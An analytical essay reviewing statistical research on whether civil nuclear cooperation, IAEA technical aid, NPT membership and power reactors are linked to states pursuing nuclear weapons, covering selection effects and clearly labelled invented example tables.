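According to a publisher's summary of Kroenig's 2010 book, *Exporting the Bomb*, nearly every country with a nuclear arsenal received substantial help at some point. But under the article's stricter definition, only three of the nine countries that acquired weapons by 2000 had received sensitive help, or four of ten if North Korea is included. The summary's claim must be based on a looser definition of help, and the hazard ratios don't apply to it.

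### Reactor help and the negative sign

In an endnote, Kroenig reports that he also tested a milder kind of assistance, whether a country had ever received foreign help in building a research or power reactor. The coefficient was negative in every model that included this variable, and statistically significant in some. Taken at face value, this result means that countries that received reactor help were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons than comparable countries that did not receive it. The result for sensitive help stayed the same.

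According to Michael's review, Kroenig's 2010 book found no evidence that nonsensitive civil cooperation spreads weapons. Kroenig suggests that the NPT exchange may work, with countries giving up the option of a bomb in return for help with research and energy. Miller later argued that energy programmes bring political restraints of their own.

The negative sign conflicts with Fuhrmann's conclusion in *Spreading Temptation* that even help with reactors spreads weapons. Part of the disagreement may come from what each author measured. Fuhrmann counted agreements, which need not involve a reactor. Kroenig used a yes-or-no variable that has the same value for a country with one small research reactor as for one with ten imported power stations. If the danger grows with the amount of help, such a variable could miss it, which might explain a weak result but doesn't readily explain a negative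 one.

Differences in what counts as sensitive may matter more. Suppliers sometimes provide reactors and reprocessing together, as France did at Dimona. If a count of agreements doesn't separate out the sensitive ones, a few exceptional transfers can make ordinary cooperation look dangerous. Kroenig's approach can instead make ordinary cooperation look too safe. Suppose that importing reactors gives a country the engineers and the excuse to ask for a reprocessing plant, and the plant then leads to a bomb. In a model that also includes sensitive help, the reactor coefficient would exclude that route, because sensitive help is a post-treatment variable. It would describe only the effect of reactors among countries with the same access to sensitive technology.

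The negative sign comes from comparing states after adjusting for their industry, rivalries and other characteristics. It doesn't mean that states with the bomb did without foreign reactors, since Israel and India both had them. Suppliers may also have refused reactors to governments they suspected of wanting weapons, which would make reactor recipients look safe even if reactors had no effect. Kroenig reports the sign of the coefficient but not its size, so readers can't judge whether the association is large enough to matter.

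Kroenig later described the two lines of research as complementary. In *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, an introduction to a journal issue, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) cite Kroenig on sensitive transfers and Fuhrmann on peaceful agreements as arguing that each can raise the risk of proliferation. They don't mention the reactor result. In 2011, the political scientist Scott Sagan reviewed the field in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* and concluded that researchers still lacked robust knowledge of how civil nuclear power programmes relate to acquiring weapons.

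## Technical aid from the IAEA, and the effect of treaty membership

Fuhrmann and Kroenig both studied aid from one government to another, where each supplier had its own political reasons for choosing the recipient. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied aid from the IAEA, which gives its member states equipment, training and expert advice through technical cooperation projects. They examined projects since 1972 and found that some of this aid is also linked to proliferation. According to Gartzke and Kroenig, the states at increased risk of acquiring nuclear weapons were mainly those with projects on the nuclear fuel cycle.

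The projects are supposed to have the opposite effect. The usual reasoning is that a state that gets the peaceful technology promised in Article IV of the NPT has less reason to seek a bomb. Gartzke and Kroenig suggest that the IAEA consider altering or scaling back its fuel-cycle projects. They add that officials can change technical cooperation, whereas nobody can hold back world economic growth to keep countries from developing the industry a bomb requires.

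### A supplier that is not an ally

Governments request projects from the IAEA. Its staff assess each proposal, and the Board of Governors, a group of member states that includes the main nuclear suppliers, approves the programme. A government doesn't have to belong to the NPT to apply. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, but both belong to the IAEA and can receive projects. Many projects are small and provide only a visiting expert, a few fellowships or some laboratory equipment.

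Bilateral suppliers favour their friends and may also give them arms, money or diplomatic cover, any of which could explain a link between bilateral help and proliferation. The IAEA is not allied with any state, so such favours are less likely to explain a link between its projects and proliferation. Politics still affects the programme, since governments fund it and vote on it.

The projects also cover less than bilateral deals can. Since 1977 the IAEA has excluded enrichment and reprocessing from technical cooperation, so later projects shouldn't include the main technologies in Kroenig's definition of sensitive transfers. Fuel-cycle projects can still cover uranium prospecting, fuel manufacture, running reactors or storing spent fuel. If this kind of help makes weapons more likely, that supports Fuhrmann's warning about ordinary civil help and makes Kroenig's negative coefficient for reactors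 less reassuring. But nine of Kroenig's twelve recipients first got sensitive help after 1972, and some of them may have had IAEA projects in the same years. Unless a model holds sensitive transfers fixed, it could attribute the effect of transfers from France, China or Pakistan to the IAEA projects.

Much of the IAEA's technical aid goes to medicine and farming, such as radiotherapy clinics or sterilising insect pests with radiation. Separating fuel-cycle projects from this other work therefore provides the same kind of check that safety agreements allow in Fuhrmann's data. Gartzke and Kroenig report a raised risk only for certain types of project, which counts against the idea that governments with weapons ambitions sign up for every kind of nuclear cooperation.

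The comparison can't rule out a more specific motive. A government that wants a bomb will ask for training in uranium processing, not in pest control. Economic development could also produce the pattern, because industrialising countries will ask for different projects from poor farming countries and are more likely to seek weapons anyway. Many projects are small, which makes both explanations more plausible. A few fellowships seem unlikely to lead a country with no interest in a bomb to build one, but a government's request for them may be a good sign of what it already intends.

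### Starting a programme and keeping it going

Only four states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1972, so researchers studying this period have to learn mostly from weapons programmes, including those that failed. Brown and Kaplow analysed the start of a programme separately from its continuation.

The distinction matters because help could lengthen weapons programmes without causing any. Suppose 10 percent of governments without help abandon their programmes each year, compared with 5 percent of those with help. The average programme then lasts ten years without help and twenty with it. Even if help never leads a government to start a programme, a researcher who counts country-years with a programme will find about twice as many among recipients as among comparable non-recipients. The researcher could easily misread this as evidence that help causes peaceful states to seek weapons.

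An analysis of continuation compares states that have already decided to seek a weapon. If aid were linked to continuation, the natural response would be to refuse fuel-cycle projects to suspect governments rather than cut them for everyone. A link between aid and the decision to start seeking a weapon would be more worrying for the IAEA, because it might involve governments that had no such plans when they applied for aid.

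Cause and effect are also easiest to confuse in the continuation analysis. A government that is already working on a bomb knows which skills it lacks, and it can request help with them from the IAEA for stated civil purposes. The longer the programme runs, the more requests the government can make. Researchers can reduce the problem by counting only projects from earlier years, but some of those projects may also have been requested to support the weapons programme if it was already running.

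The 1972 start date also affects which countries can contribute to each analysis. According to the dates in Way and Weeks, Libya began its pursuit in 1970, so it can contribute only to the analysis of whether aid is associated with continuing. Egypt and Australia gave up within two years of 1972 and add little. South Africa, Iraq and Iran began later and can contribute to both analyses.

### Members and non-members of the NPT

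Most nuclear help since 1970 has gone to countries under some treaty obligation, which might make that help safer. A researcher can test this with an interaction term between the number of cooperation agreements and NPT membership, like the one used for crises. If the term is negative and cancels the effect of agreements among non-members, agreements are dangerous only outside the treaty. An interaction between agreements and the calendar year would show whether agreements have become less dangerous over time.

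The two terms are difficult to tell apart, because treaty membership grew while other controls tightened. Suppliers agreed on export controls in the 1970s. South Africa, France, China, Argentina, Brazil and many others joined the NPT in the 1990s, and the IAEA strengthened its inspections after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret programme. By the early 2000s India, Israel and Pakistan were almost the only states that had never joined, and they already had weapons, so there were almost no non-members without weapons to compare with members. There are also few cases of states pursuing weapons while belonging to the treaty, among them Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea.

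Researchers disagree even on the simpler question of whether treaty membership reduces proliferation. A review from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduces a tally of thirteen quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies draw on largely the same small set of weapons programmes, so they are not independent tests.

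The main difficulty in measuring the effect of treaty membership is that governments choose whether to join. Some never wanted a bomb and lose nothing by signing. Others want one but join under pressure from allies or to get nuclear technology, and are then held back by inspections and the threat of sanctions. A third group has nuclear ambitions but inherited a membership that it can't leave without raising alarm. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, but all three look the same in a dataset.

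Even a well-known case like Australia is hard to classify. Way and Weeks date the end of its pursuit to 1973, the year it ratified the NPT, which suggests that the treaty restrained it. Jo and Gartzke record no Australian weapons programme at all, which would mean the country had nothing to give up. A Labor government took office in December 1972 and ratified the treaty within weeks, so the change of government may explain both the ratification and the end of any interest in a bomb.

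Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. As CSIS reports, the estimated yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was nearly six times as high for non-members (6.65 percent) as for members (1.14 percent).

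The percentages probably count years in which a programme was under way, or describe a matched group that was unusually prone to seek weapons. If the first figure were the chance that a typical non-member starts a programme in a given year, about half of the dozens of states still outside the treaty in the 1970s would have started one within a decade, far more than did. The ratio between the percentages is more informative than either number.

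Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated that an unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their result. A minor omission, such as a badly measured alliance, probably wouldn't be enough, but a leader's secret decision to build a bomb could be. The CSIS review calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but concludes that the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify from this kind of data.

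### Help as a reason to join

Uncertainty about the treaty's effect matters when assessing nuclear assistance, because suppliers have used assistance to persuade states to join. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, statistical work on the dangers of assistance has overshadowed this use. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, most major suppliers made assistance conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements. The analysis presents case studies of governments' decisions as evidence that this offer was effective. A state that has joined the NPT faces more serious consequences if it later decides to seek a bomb.

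If that is right, NPT membership is a post-treatment variable, and a model that controls for it leaves out any benefit from states joining the treaty to get help. In the invented figures below, help doubles the risk for both members and non-members, but the offer of help also raises membership from 50% of states to 90%.

| Invented situation | Share in the NPT | Yearly risk, members | Yearly risk, non-members | Average yearly risk |
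|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.60% |
| Help, offered in return for joining | 90% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.56% |

A regression that controlled for membership would correctly show that help doubles the risk within each group. The average risk still falls slightly because so many more states are in the safer group.

The fall in risk depends on membership itself causing it. If members have a lower risk only because states without nuclear ambitions tend to join, getting the rest to join wouldn't change their intentions, and help would double the average risk from 0.6 to 1.2 percent. A supplier therefore can't tell from the statistics on assistance alone whether offering help in exchange for membership is a good policy.

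The argument also applies better to reactor sales, which governments can make conditional on joining the NPT, than to IAEA projects, which are open to states outside it. Scaling back IAEA fuel-cycle projects, as Gartzke and Kroenig suggest, would give up less leverage over membership than cutting bilateral help. It might still weaken the general promise of peaceful technology. Many states without an export industry resented the suppliers' new controls in the 1970s for that reason.

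### Why the treaty's effect may change over time

Kaplow's later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), gives reasons to think that the effect of NPT membership depends on how other states behave. A government is safer giving up nuclear weapons if its rivals do too, but it can't be sure that they will. Kaplow argues that governments therefore watch the treaty's track record, and that members are more likely to comply after a long period with few violations and more likely to cheat when cheating is widespread. The book illustrates this argument with Japan's deliberations about nuclear weapons and supports it with statistical tests on weapons programmes among NPT members.

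The same concern affects who joins the NPT. *Signing Away the Bomb* argues that stronger enforcement can attract members, because signs that the treaty works reassure governments that others will keep their side of the exchange. Scholars of international organisations often assume the opposite, that stricter treaties attract fewer members. The paper's evidence comes from the ratification decisions of Australia and Switzerland and from data on membership.

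However, the effect of a good record is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. The treaty's standing improved in the early 1990s as South Africa dismantled its weapons and new members joined, but the Cold War also ended in those years, and many governments had less to fear. It is also unclear which events count as part of the record. India and Pakistan broke no NPT commitment when they tested weapons in 1998, because neither had joined, but the weak international response still led Japan to question the system's strength.

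If Kaplow is right, studies of nuclear help may also miss part of its effect. They compare countries that received help with countries that didn't, and assume that help to one country doesn't affect the others. India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a Canadian reactor, damaged confidence in the treaty well beyond India. If the test made other governments more interested in weapons, whether or not they had received help, comparing the two groups would not detect the increase. But the test also led suppliers to tighten export controls and to press capable states to join the NPT, so the wider effect of Canada's help could have been to increase or reduce proliferation.

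In a conference paper, Kaplow (2015) also proposes a "nonproliferation score", which combines evidence from several agreements to measure a state's intentions. The paper argues that the agreements together are better evidence than any one of them. NPT membership alone is weak evidence, since Iraq was a member while it worked on a bomb. A state that also accepts tougher inspections and a ban on nuclear tests has given up more of the options that a secret programme would need. The score could replace simple NPT membership in statistical studies and help researchers compare recipients of nuclear help with states that had similar intentions. They would need to measure it before the help arrived, because a government may sign further agreements to get a reactor.

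## Power reactors built or under construction

Agreements, sensitive transfers and IAEA projects all measure outside help. Miller instead counted a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction, whoever built it. States with such programmes were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons, and those that did pursue them were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller argues that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

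Miller leaves out research reactors for three reasons. Countries such as Egypt and Turkey already have them, so the policy question is what happens when these countries add power stations. Many others, including Denmark and Ghana, have had research reactors without going on to build power stations. Energy programmes are also larger and have different political weak points, so they need a separate test. Miller adds that testing whether any nuclear knowledge is associated with weapons would be nearly circular, since no state can build a bomb without such knowledge.

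### Means, motive and cover

Earlier writers had suggested that an energy programme could give a country the means to build a bomb by training engineers, producing plutonium in spent fuel and creating a use for enrichment or reprocessing plants. If so, countries with energy programmes should start more weapons programmes and finish more of them.

An energy programme could also create a motive to seek nuclear weapons. Once a country has a nuclear establishment, its officials may lobby for a weapon because it would bring them money and prestige. If so, countries with energy programmes should be more likely to start weapons programmes.

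Finally, a nuclear power programme could provide cover for a weapons programme. A government that buys an enrichment plant can say that it needs fuel for its power stations, which makes it harder for other governments to object. Cover is useful only to a government that already wants a bomb, so this argument predicts that power programmes make weapons programmes more likely to succeed but not more likely to start.

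### Fifteen starts in 6,198 country-years

From 1945 to 2009, twenty-eight states had a nuclear energy programme and never pursued nuclear weapons, according to Way's dates. Several of them, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys, faced serious military threats. Seventeen states pursued weapons at some time after 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. Only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had an energy programme before they pursued weapons.

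Two of those five are doubtful cases. Argentina is the only one that had a reactor running before its pursuit began, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Iran started building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, but work stopped during the Iran-Iraq War, which is also when its weapons programme began.

Five more countries (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan) began building power reactors after starting a weapons programme, so the reactors can't have led them to seek a bomb. But this order fits the argument about cover, because a government already seeking a bomb has an extra reason to start an energy programme.

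The figure of twenty-eight means little without a comparison. Thirty-three states had an energy programme before any pursuit of weapons, and five of those states, or 15 percent, later pursued them. Of the roughly 160 other countries, twelve did, or about 8 percent. These shares don't account for how long each country had a reactor, so Miller also compares yearly rates between 1954 and 2000. The last column of the table below gives each rate multiplied by the number of country-years.

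| Country-years, 1954–2000 | Number | Yearly probability of starting pursuit | Implied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |

The first two rows and the last two divide the same fifteen starts in different ways. Three of the starts came while a country was building its first reactors, and they are enough to turn a slightly lower rate into one that is two and a half times as high. (The table has four starts with an energy programme, not five, presumably because Miller links each year's reactors to the next year's decision and one country took both steps at almost the same time.)

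We can conclude very little from the first comparison because countries with an operating reactor had only one start. One more would have raised their rate to 0.34 percent, above the rate for everyone else. The second comparison is more informative, but chance could still explain it. If the fifteen starts had fallen at random across all the country-years, four or more would have landed in those with an energy programme about 11 percent of the time. Without Iran, there are three starts in country-years with an energy programme and eleven in the rest. The ratio between the rates falls from 2.5 to about 1.9, and chance would produce a result like that about a quarter of the time.

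### The nine models

Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could make them more likely to seek a bomb for other reasons. Miller therefore ran nine logistic regressions on the odds that a country would start pursuing nuclear weapons. Each pairs one of three measures of an energy programme (a reactor operating or under construction, a reactor operating, or the number of reactors operating) with one of three sets of controls. The simplest set accounts only for time. Another includes income per person and the steel-and-electricity measure from Singh and Way. The last includes political factors such as rivalries, recent military disputes, nuclear-armed allies, trade and democracy.

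The coefficient for energy programmes is negative in seven of the nine models and is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 95 percent level in any of them. The largest positive coefficient, 1.0, comes from the model that uses the broadest measure and controls only for time. It corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.7, with a p-value of 0.09. That p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.9 to 8.6. Without Iran, the odds ratio falls to about 2.1 and the p-value rises to 0.26.

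When Miller controls for income and industrial capacity, the odds ratio for energy programmes drops to 1.4, while the ratio for industrial capacity is 7.24. At face value, an energy programme raises the odds of pursuit by 40 percent, which is not trivial but is far less than the difference associated with industrial capacity.

Miller left out cooperation agreements, sensitive transfers, NPT membership and Jo and Gartzke's scale of nuclear capacity to avoid controlling for post-treatment variables, which reactors could affect. Adding NPT membership or other measures of capacity made no real difference to the results. The industrial measure may still be partly a post-treatment variable, because one of its two conditions is generating capacity above 5,000 megawatts, and a single large reactor can supply a fifth of that. The resulting error is probably small, since most countries that build reactors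 already have plenty of other power stations.

The result also held with the lists of weapons programmes by Jo and Gartzke and by Bleek, with exploration as the outcome instead of pursuit, and when only the years after 1968 were included. In another twenty-four models, which added the controls step by step, energy programmes significantly raised the odds of pursuit just once, and that effect disappeared when Miller controlled for industry. But these models mostly rely on the same few weapons programme starts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent tests would be.

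### Did reactors help weapons programmes succeed?

Seven of the seventeen weapons programmes since 1954 produced a bomb. Of the nine countries that had an energy programme when their weapons effort ended (or in 2017, for efforts that may still be under way), France, India, Pakistan and South Africa succeeded, a rate of 44 percent. Of the eight without one, China, Israel and North Korea succeeded, a rate of 37.5 percent. A difference this small could easily be chance.

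North Korea is hard to classify. It kept its reactors secret for years, and satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to them. In 2002 an American-led consortium began building it a power reactor under a deal that had frozen its plutonium programme, but construction stopped a year later. Miller counts North Korea as having no energy programme. Reclassifying this one country triples the gap in success rates, to 50 percent with an energy programme and 29 percent without. With Bleek's list, countries without an energy programme have a higher success rate than those with one under Miller's classification (60 percent against 50), but a slightly lower rate if North Korea is reclassified (50 against 55).

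Three countries built a bomb without an energy programme, so a bomb does not require one. We can't tell from these figures whether an energy programme is effective cover for a weapons programme.

### Easier to detect

If reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, something must offset that advantage for the overall effect to be near zero. Miller proposes two political restraints, and the first is detection. An energy programme is public and usually brings inspectors. The country also buys equipment from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies chances to collect information and even to infiltrate the programme. If it asks for enrichment or reprocessing plants as well, other governments become suspicious, because a small energy programme can rarely justify their cost.

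A government that avoids power reactors can attract less attention. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier provided a large reactor. Iraq turned to enrichment instead and kept most of the work hidden until the 1991 Gulf War.

To test this restraint, Miller used sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were pursuing weapons. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had already judged whether each assessment was right. Miller reports percentages, which imply these numbers:

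| American assessment of the weapons programme | Country with an energy programme | Country without one |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 4 (15%) | 17 (52%) |
| About right | 10 (37%) | 11 (33%) |
| Too high | 13 (48%) | 5 (15%) |
| Total | 27 | 33 |

American intelligence agencies were much less likely to underestimate a country's weapons programme when it also had a nuclear energy programme, but they overestimated far more often, so their estimates were hardly more likely to be correct. Reactors seem to have made the agencies more suspicious rather than better informed. Suspicion may be enough to restrain a government, since other countries can impose sanctions even when the estimate is exaggerated.

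The sample may be biased, because officials choose which assessments to declassify and may prefer to keep embarrassing ones secret. When Miller counted only operating reactors, the difference in underestimates was no longer statistically significant.

Miller also found that states pursuing weapons were more often under American sanctions when they had a nuclear energy programme. Between 1945 and 2000, the United States had sanctions in place in 29 percent of the country-years in which such a state had an energy programme, compared with 8.9 percent of those in which it had none. The difference remained after Miller adjusted for whether the country was an American ally or adversary and for the stricter laws that Congress passed in the 1970s. However, both tests cover only governments that were already seeking a bomb, so they don't show directly that the fear of detection stopped others from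 starting.

### More to lose from sanctions

The second restraint is that sanctions do more harm to a country that depends on nuclear trade, because if it loses its suppliers it may lose part of its electricity. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium. In 2017 thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for these reactors, and firms from five countries built most reactors for export.

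Taiwan is Miller's clearest example. In 1977 its officials met to discuss American demands over its nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept the demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

Sweden had planned its energy programme partly as a source of plutonium for weapons. But the United States supplied the programme's heavy water under a cooperation agreement, and using it for a bomb would have broken the spirit of that agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that light-water reactors made more financial sense, and these required American fuel and inspections. The energy programme had therefore made Sweden dependent on the United States, which opposed a Swedish bomb.

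Japan's experience counts against the argument about motive, since it shows that a nuclear establishment that depends on foreign trade can lobby against weapons as well as for them. When North Korea tested a weapon in 2006, officials in the Japanese nuclear industry opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb, because the discussion might endanger their plans for reprocessing.

Miller uses these cases, along with South Korea, to check whether the mechanism is plausible, not to prove it. All four countries were friends or allies of the United States and had other reasons to give way. Taiwan and South Korea, for example, feared losing American military protection.

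The restraint failed in the four countries that built a bomb alongside an energy programme. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about the bomb. Suppliers therefore gain leverage from reactors only if they are willing to use it.

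Miller developed this point in a book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which argues that sanctions work when the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States. In a roundtable on the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) largely accepted that American sanctions had curbed proliferation. Fuhrmann took the book to imply that without American policy there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, pointed out that suppliers tightened export controls in the same years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of sanctions.

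On this view, fear that reactors would spread nuclear weapons helped to weaken the link between the two, because it led governments to create inspections, export rules and sanctions. Miller calls the old belief a partly "self-defeating prophecy". The near-zero effect applies to reactors under those policies, so we can't infer from it what effect reactors would have without them.

### How agreements can predict weapons when reactors do not

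Fuhrmann found that agreements on nuclear power in particular were associated with the pursuit of weapons. Miller's result seems to contradict this, but signing an agreement did not always lead to building a reactor. Miller lists twenty-four countries that signed one between 1945 and 2003 and did not begin building a power reactor in that period, including Denmark, Ireland, Indonesia and Chile.

Five of the twenty-four (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued nuclear weapons at some point. Fuhrmann counts them as countries with power agreements, while Miller counts them as countries without an energy programme. If they signed their agreements before they began to seek weapons, these five cases strengthen the link between agreements and weapons pursuit and weaken the link between reactors and weapons pursuit. Both results can be correct because they describe different groups of countries.

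Miller suggests that the political restraints are weaker for agreements than for power reactors. Ending an agreement may do a country almost no harm, while losing fuel for its power stations could damage its whole economy. A less reassuring explanation is that the countries that finish reactors are mostly rich and stable, and that suspected weapons ambitions can stop a project. Libya, for example, failed to get a power reactor after other governments intervened. But Miller looked for other countries where such pressure had succeeded and found none, and Libya was already seeking a bomb by then.

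Kroenig's negative coefficient for reactor help points the same way as most of Miller's, although Kroenig included research reactors and measured acquisition.

### Objections to Miller's reading

The data are too thin to exclude a moderate effect. Miller admits this but argues that a large effect should have produced large positive estimates, even if imprecise, and most of the estimates were small and negative. This is a reasonable answer to the view that reactors usually lead to bombs, but a weaker one to the view that they double a small risk, because the broadest measure gives positive estimates with wide margins of error. The official summary of *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* says that states with energy programmes are not more likely, rather than not significantly more likely, to seek or acquire weapons, which is a stronger claim than the models support.

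WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, accuses Miller of favoring convenient evidence. It argues that the measure that includes reactors under construction is more complete, and that Miller plays down the doubled risk found with that measure. The group is wrong to call that result statistically significant, since the p-value is 0.10. But it has a good case for the broader measure, because engineers start learning, and governments can start asking for fuel-cycle plants, well before a reactor produces electricity.

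The group also wants to count Australia and Iraq as having energy programmes, because both used an interest in nuclear power to advance their weapons plans. Iraq used that interest to justify sending hundreds of scientists abroad for training, and many later worked on the bomb. Twelve of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons would then have had an energy programme at some point during their pursuit. But if interest in nuclear power is enough, Denmark, Ireland and many other countries that never sought a bomb would have to be counted too, and the comparison might not change much.

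Leaving out research reactors is a more serious limitation. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor, and Israel made its plutonium at Dimona without a nuclear energy programme. A supplier considering the sale of a large research reactor therefore can't take reassurance from Miller's finding.

Miller's own theory also suggests another explanation for the low numbers. If an energy programme attracts spies and inspectors, a government determined to build a bomb should avoid one. Scott Kemp has shown that a country with fairly modest technical skills can build centrifuges by itself and hide them easily. Energy programmes would then look safe partly because the most determined governments had chosen another route, and a reactor would not have changed their minds about building a bomb.

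Miller replies that the models already include the main known motives for seeking weapons, and that countries with energy programmes don't look especially easy to pressure. They have traded less relative to the size of their economies and have been less likely to receive American aid, though they have more often had nuclear-armed allies. Miller accepts, however, that preventing a country from building power reactors may not stop it from getting a bomb, because a secret programme may be just as likely to succeed.

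The restraints may also be weakening. In 2017 American firms had won only four of the sixty reactor projects under way worldwide. Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a policy brief by Miller, warns that the United States is losing the leverage that made sanctions painful. Russia now dominates exports. It has usually supplied fuel and taken it back once spent, which leaves buyers with less plutonium, but Miller thinks it could become less strict as its relations with Washington worsen. The American position among new buyers has not recovered much since. According to The Loop's *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment*, Poland has the most advanced Western-backed project in a country new to nuclear power, and construction there has not begun.

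### States that can enrich or reprocess but have no bomb

Even if energy programmes rarely lead to nuclear weapons, they may leave countries close to having them, a position political scientists call nuclear latency. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) measures latency by whether a country had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, even a small laboratory one. It identifies thirty-one such countries between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons. Miller adds that fifteen of the other twenty-one had energy programmes.

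This measure tracks the ability to make a bomb more closely than Jo and Gartzke's scale, which gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela its top score in 2001 although none of them could make weapons material. Twenty-seven of the thirty-one countries had government-approved foreign help with at least one plant. That is more than twice the number of recipients in Kroenig's table, so the two datasets must define sensitive help differently.

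Governments might stop at latency and stay there if it gave them some of the benefits of a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that latent states were nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a military dispute, perhaps because attackers feared pushing them into building weapons. But Mehta and Whitlark, who used a different design and looked at violent disputes, found in 2017 that latency gave no such protection. They also found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions, which fits Miller's account of the political drawbacks. Tristan Volpe, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), concludes that governments have sometimes won concessions from Washington by threatening to build a bomb, but have failed more often.

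Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, followed countries through pursuit, acquisition and reversal. They found that latent states were more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, but that latent states with weapons programmes were also more likely to give them up, apparently because they could restart more easily later.

If energy programmes lead to latency, and latency leads to pursuit, Miller should have found that energy programmes have some effect on pursuit. The effect may be too small to detect in fifteen starts, or much of the link between latency and pursuit may run the other way. Twenty-two of the thirty-one countries built enrichment or reprocessing plants at least partly for military purposes, so their weapons efforts may have led to the plants.

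Miller and the critics of reactor exports also disagree about policy on enrichment and reprocessing. In *Nuclear Power's Weapons Link*, Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018) argue that the United States should export less and should require buyers such as Saudi Arabia to accept the "gold standard", a formal promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing plants and thus the capacity to make nuclear explosives. Miller agrees that these plants are dangerous but opposes requiring the promise in every deal. Buyers could turn to Russia, which doesn't require it, and the United States would then lose the fuel contracts that give it influence.

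## Who receives nuclear help, and whether the help or the motive explains the result

Measuring the effect of nuclear help on a country would require observing its history twice, once with the help and once without it. CSIS describes this ideal experiment for the NPT and notes that history happened only once. Researchers therefore compare recipients with other countries, which works only if the recipients would have behaved like the others without help. There are two reasons to doubt this. A government that privately wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civil help. Suppliers also often choose customers because they face a common threat, and that threat may make the customer want a bomb.

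The problem can be put exactly. Let R1 be the share of recipients that start a weapons programme, N0 the share of other countries that do so, and R0 the share of recipients that would have started one without help. Then:

R1 − N0 = (R1 − R0) + (R0 − N0)

Researchers can compare how often countries that received nuclear help proliferated with how often other countries did. The gap between these rates combines the effect of the help on the recipients with a selection effect, which is the difference that would have existed even if the recipients had received no help. Researchers can never observe how often the recipients would have proliferated without help, so they can't tell from the gap alone how much of it the help produced.

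### A false link and a hidden effect

The invented figures below cover 1,000 governments over ten years in two worlds. In each world, 200 governments are privately interested in a bomb, but no dataset records their interest. In the first, help has no effect, but interested governments are much more likely to get it. In the second, help doubles every government's risk of starting a weapons programme, but suppliers turn away most of the interested governments.

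| Invented governments | Starts if help has no effect and interested governments seek it | Starts if help doubles the risk and suppliers are cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Interested, help | 30 of 150 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Interested, no help | 10 of 50 (20%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
| Not interested, help | 5 of 250 (2%) | 10 of 250 (4%) |
| Not interested, no help | 11 of 550 (2%) | 11 of 550 (2%) |
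| All with help | 35 of 400 (8.75%) | 18 of 270 (6.7%) |
| All without help | 21 of 600 (3.5%) | 47 of 730 (6.4%) |

A researcher sees only the last two rows. When help has no effect, recipients are 2.5 times as likely as other governments to start a programme. When help doubles the risk, the two groups are almost equally likely to start one, because help raises the recipients' risk by 3.3 percentage points and the suppliers' caution lowers it by 3.1.

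A result like Fuhrmann's in *Spreading Temptation* can appear even if nuclear help is harmless, and one like Miller's can appear even if it is dangerous. Neither author could measure a government's private interest in a bomb.

Records of supply also omit requests that suppliers refused and requests that governments never made because they expected a refusal. ISSF's *Roundtable 11 9*, which discusses Miller's book on sanctions, raises the same problem. Leaders consider sanctions before they decide whether to seek a bomb, so a threat that deters them may not appear in the data.

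### How suppliers choose

*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) used data on more than 2,000 agreements to study why suppliers sign them. Suppliers used civil help to strengthen their allies and build ties with the enemies of their enemies, and democracies used it to support other democracies. Fuhrmann found very little support for the competing explanation based on norms and nonproliferation. This is some evidence against the idea that ordinary agreements have a large effect on proliferation that is hidden because cautious suppliers avoid risky recipients.

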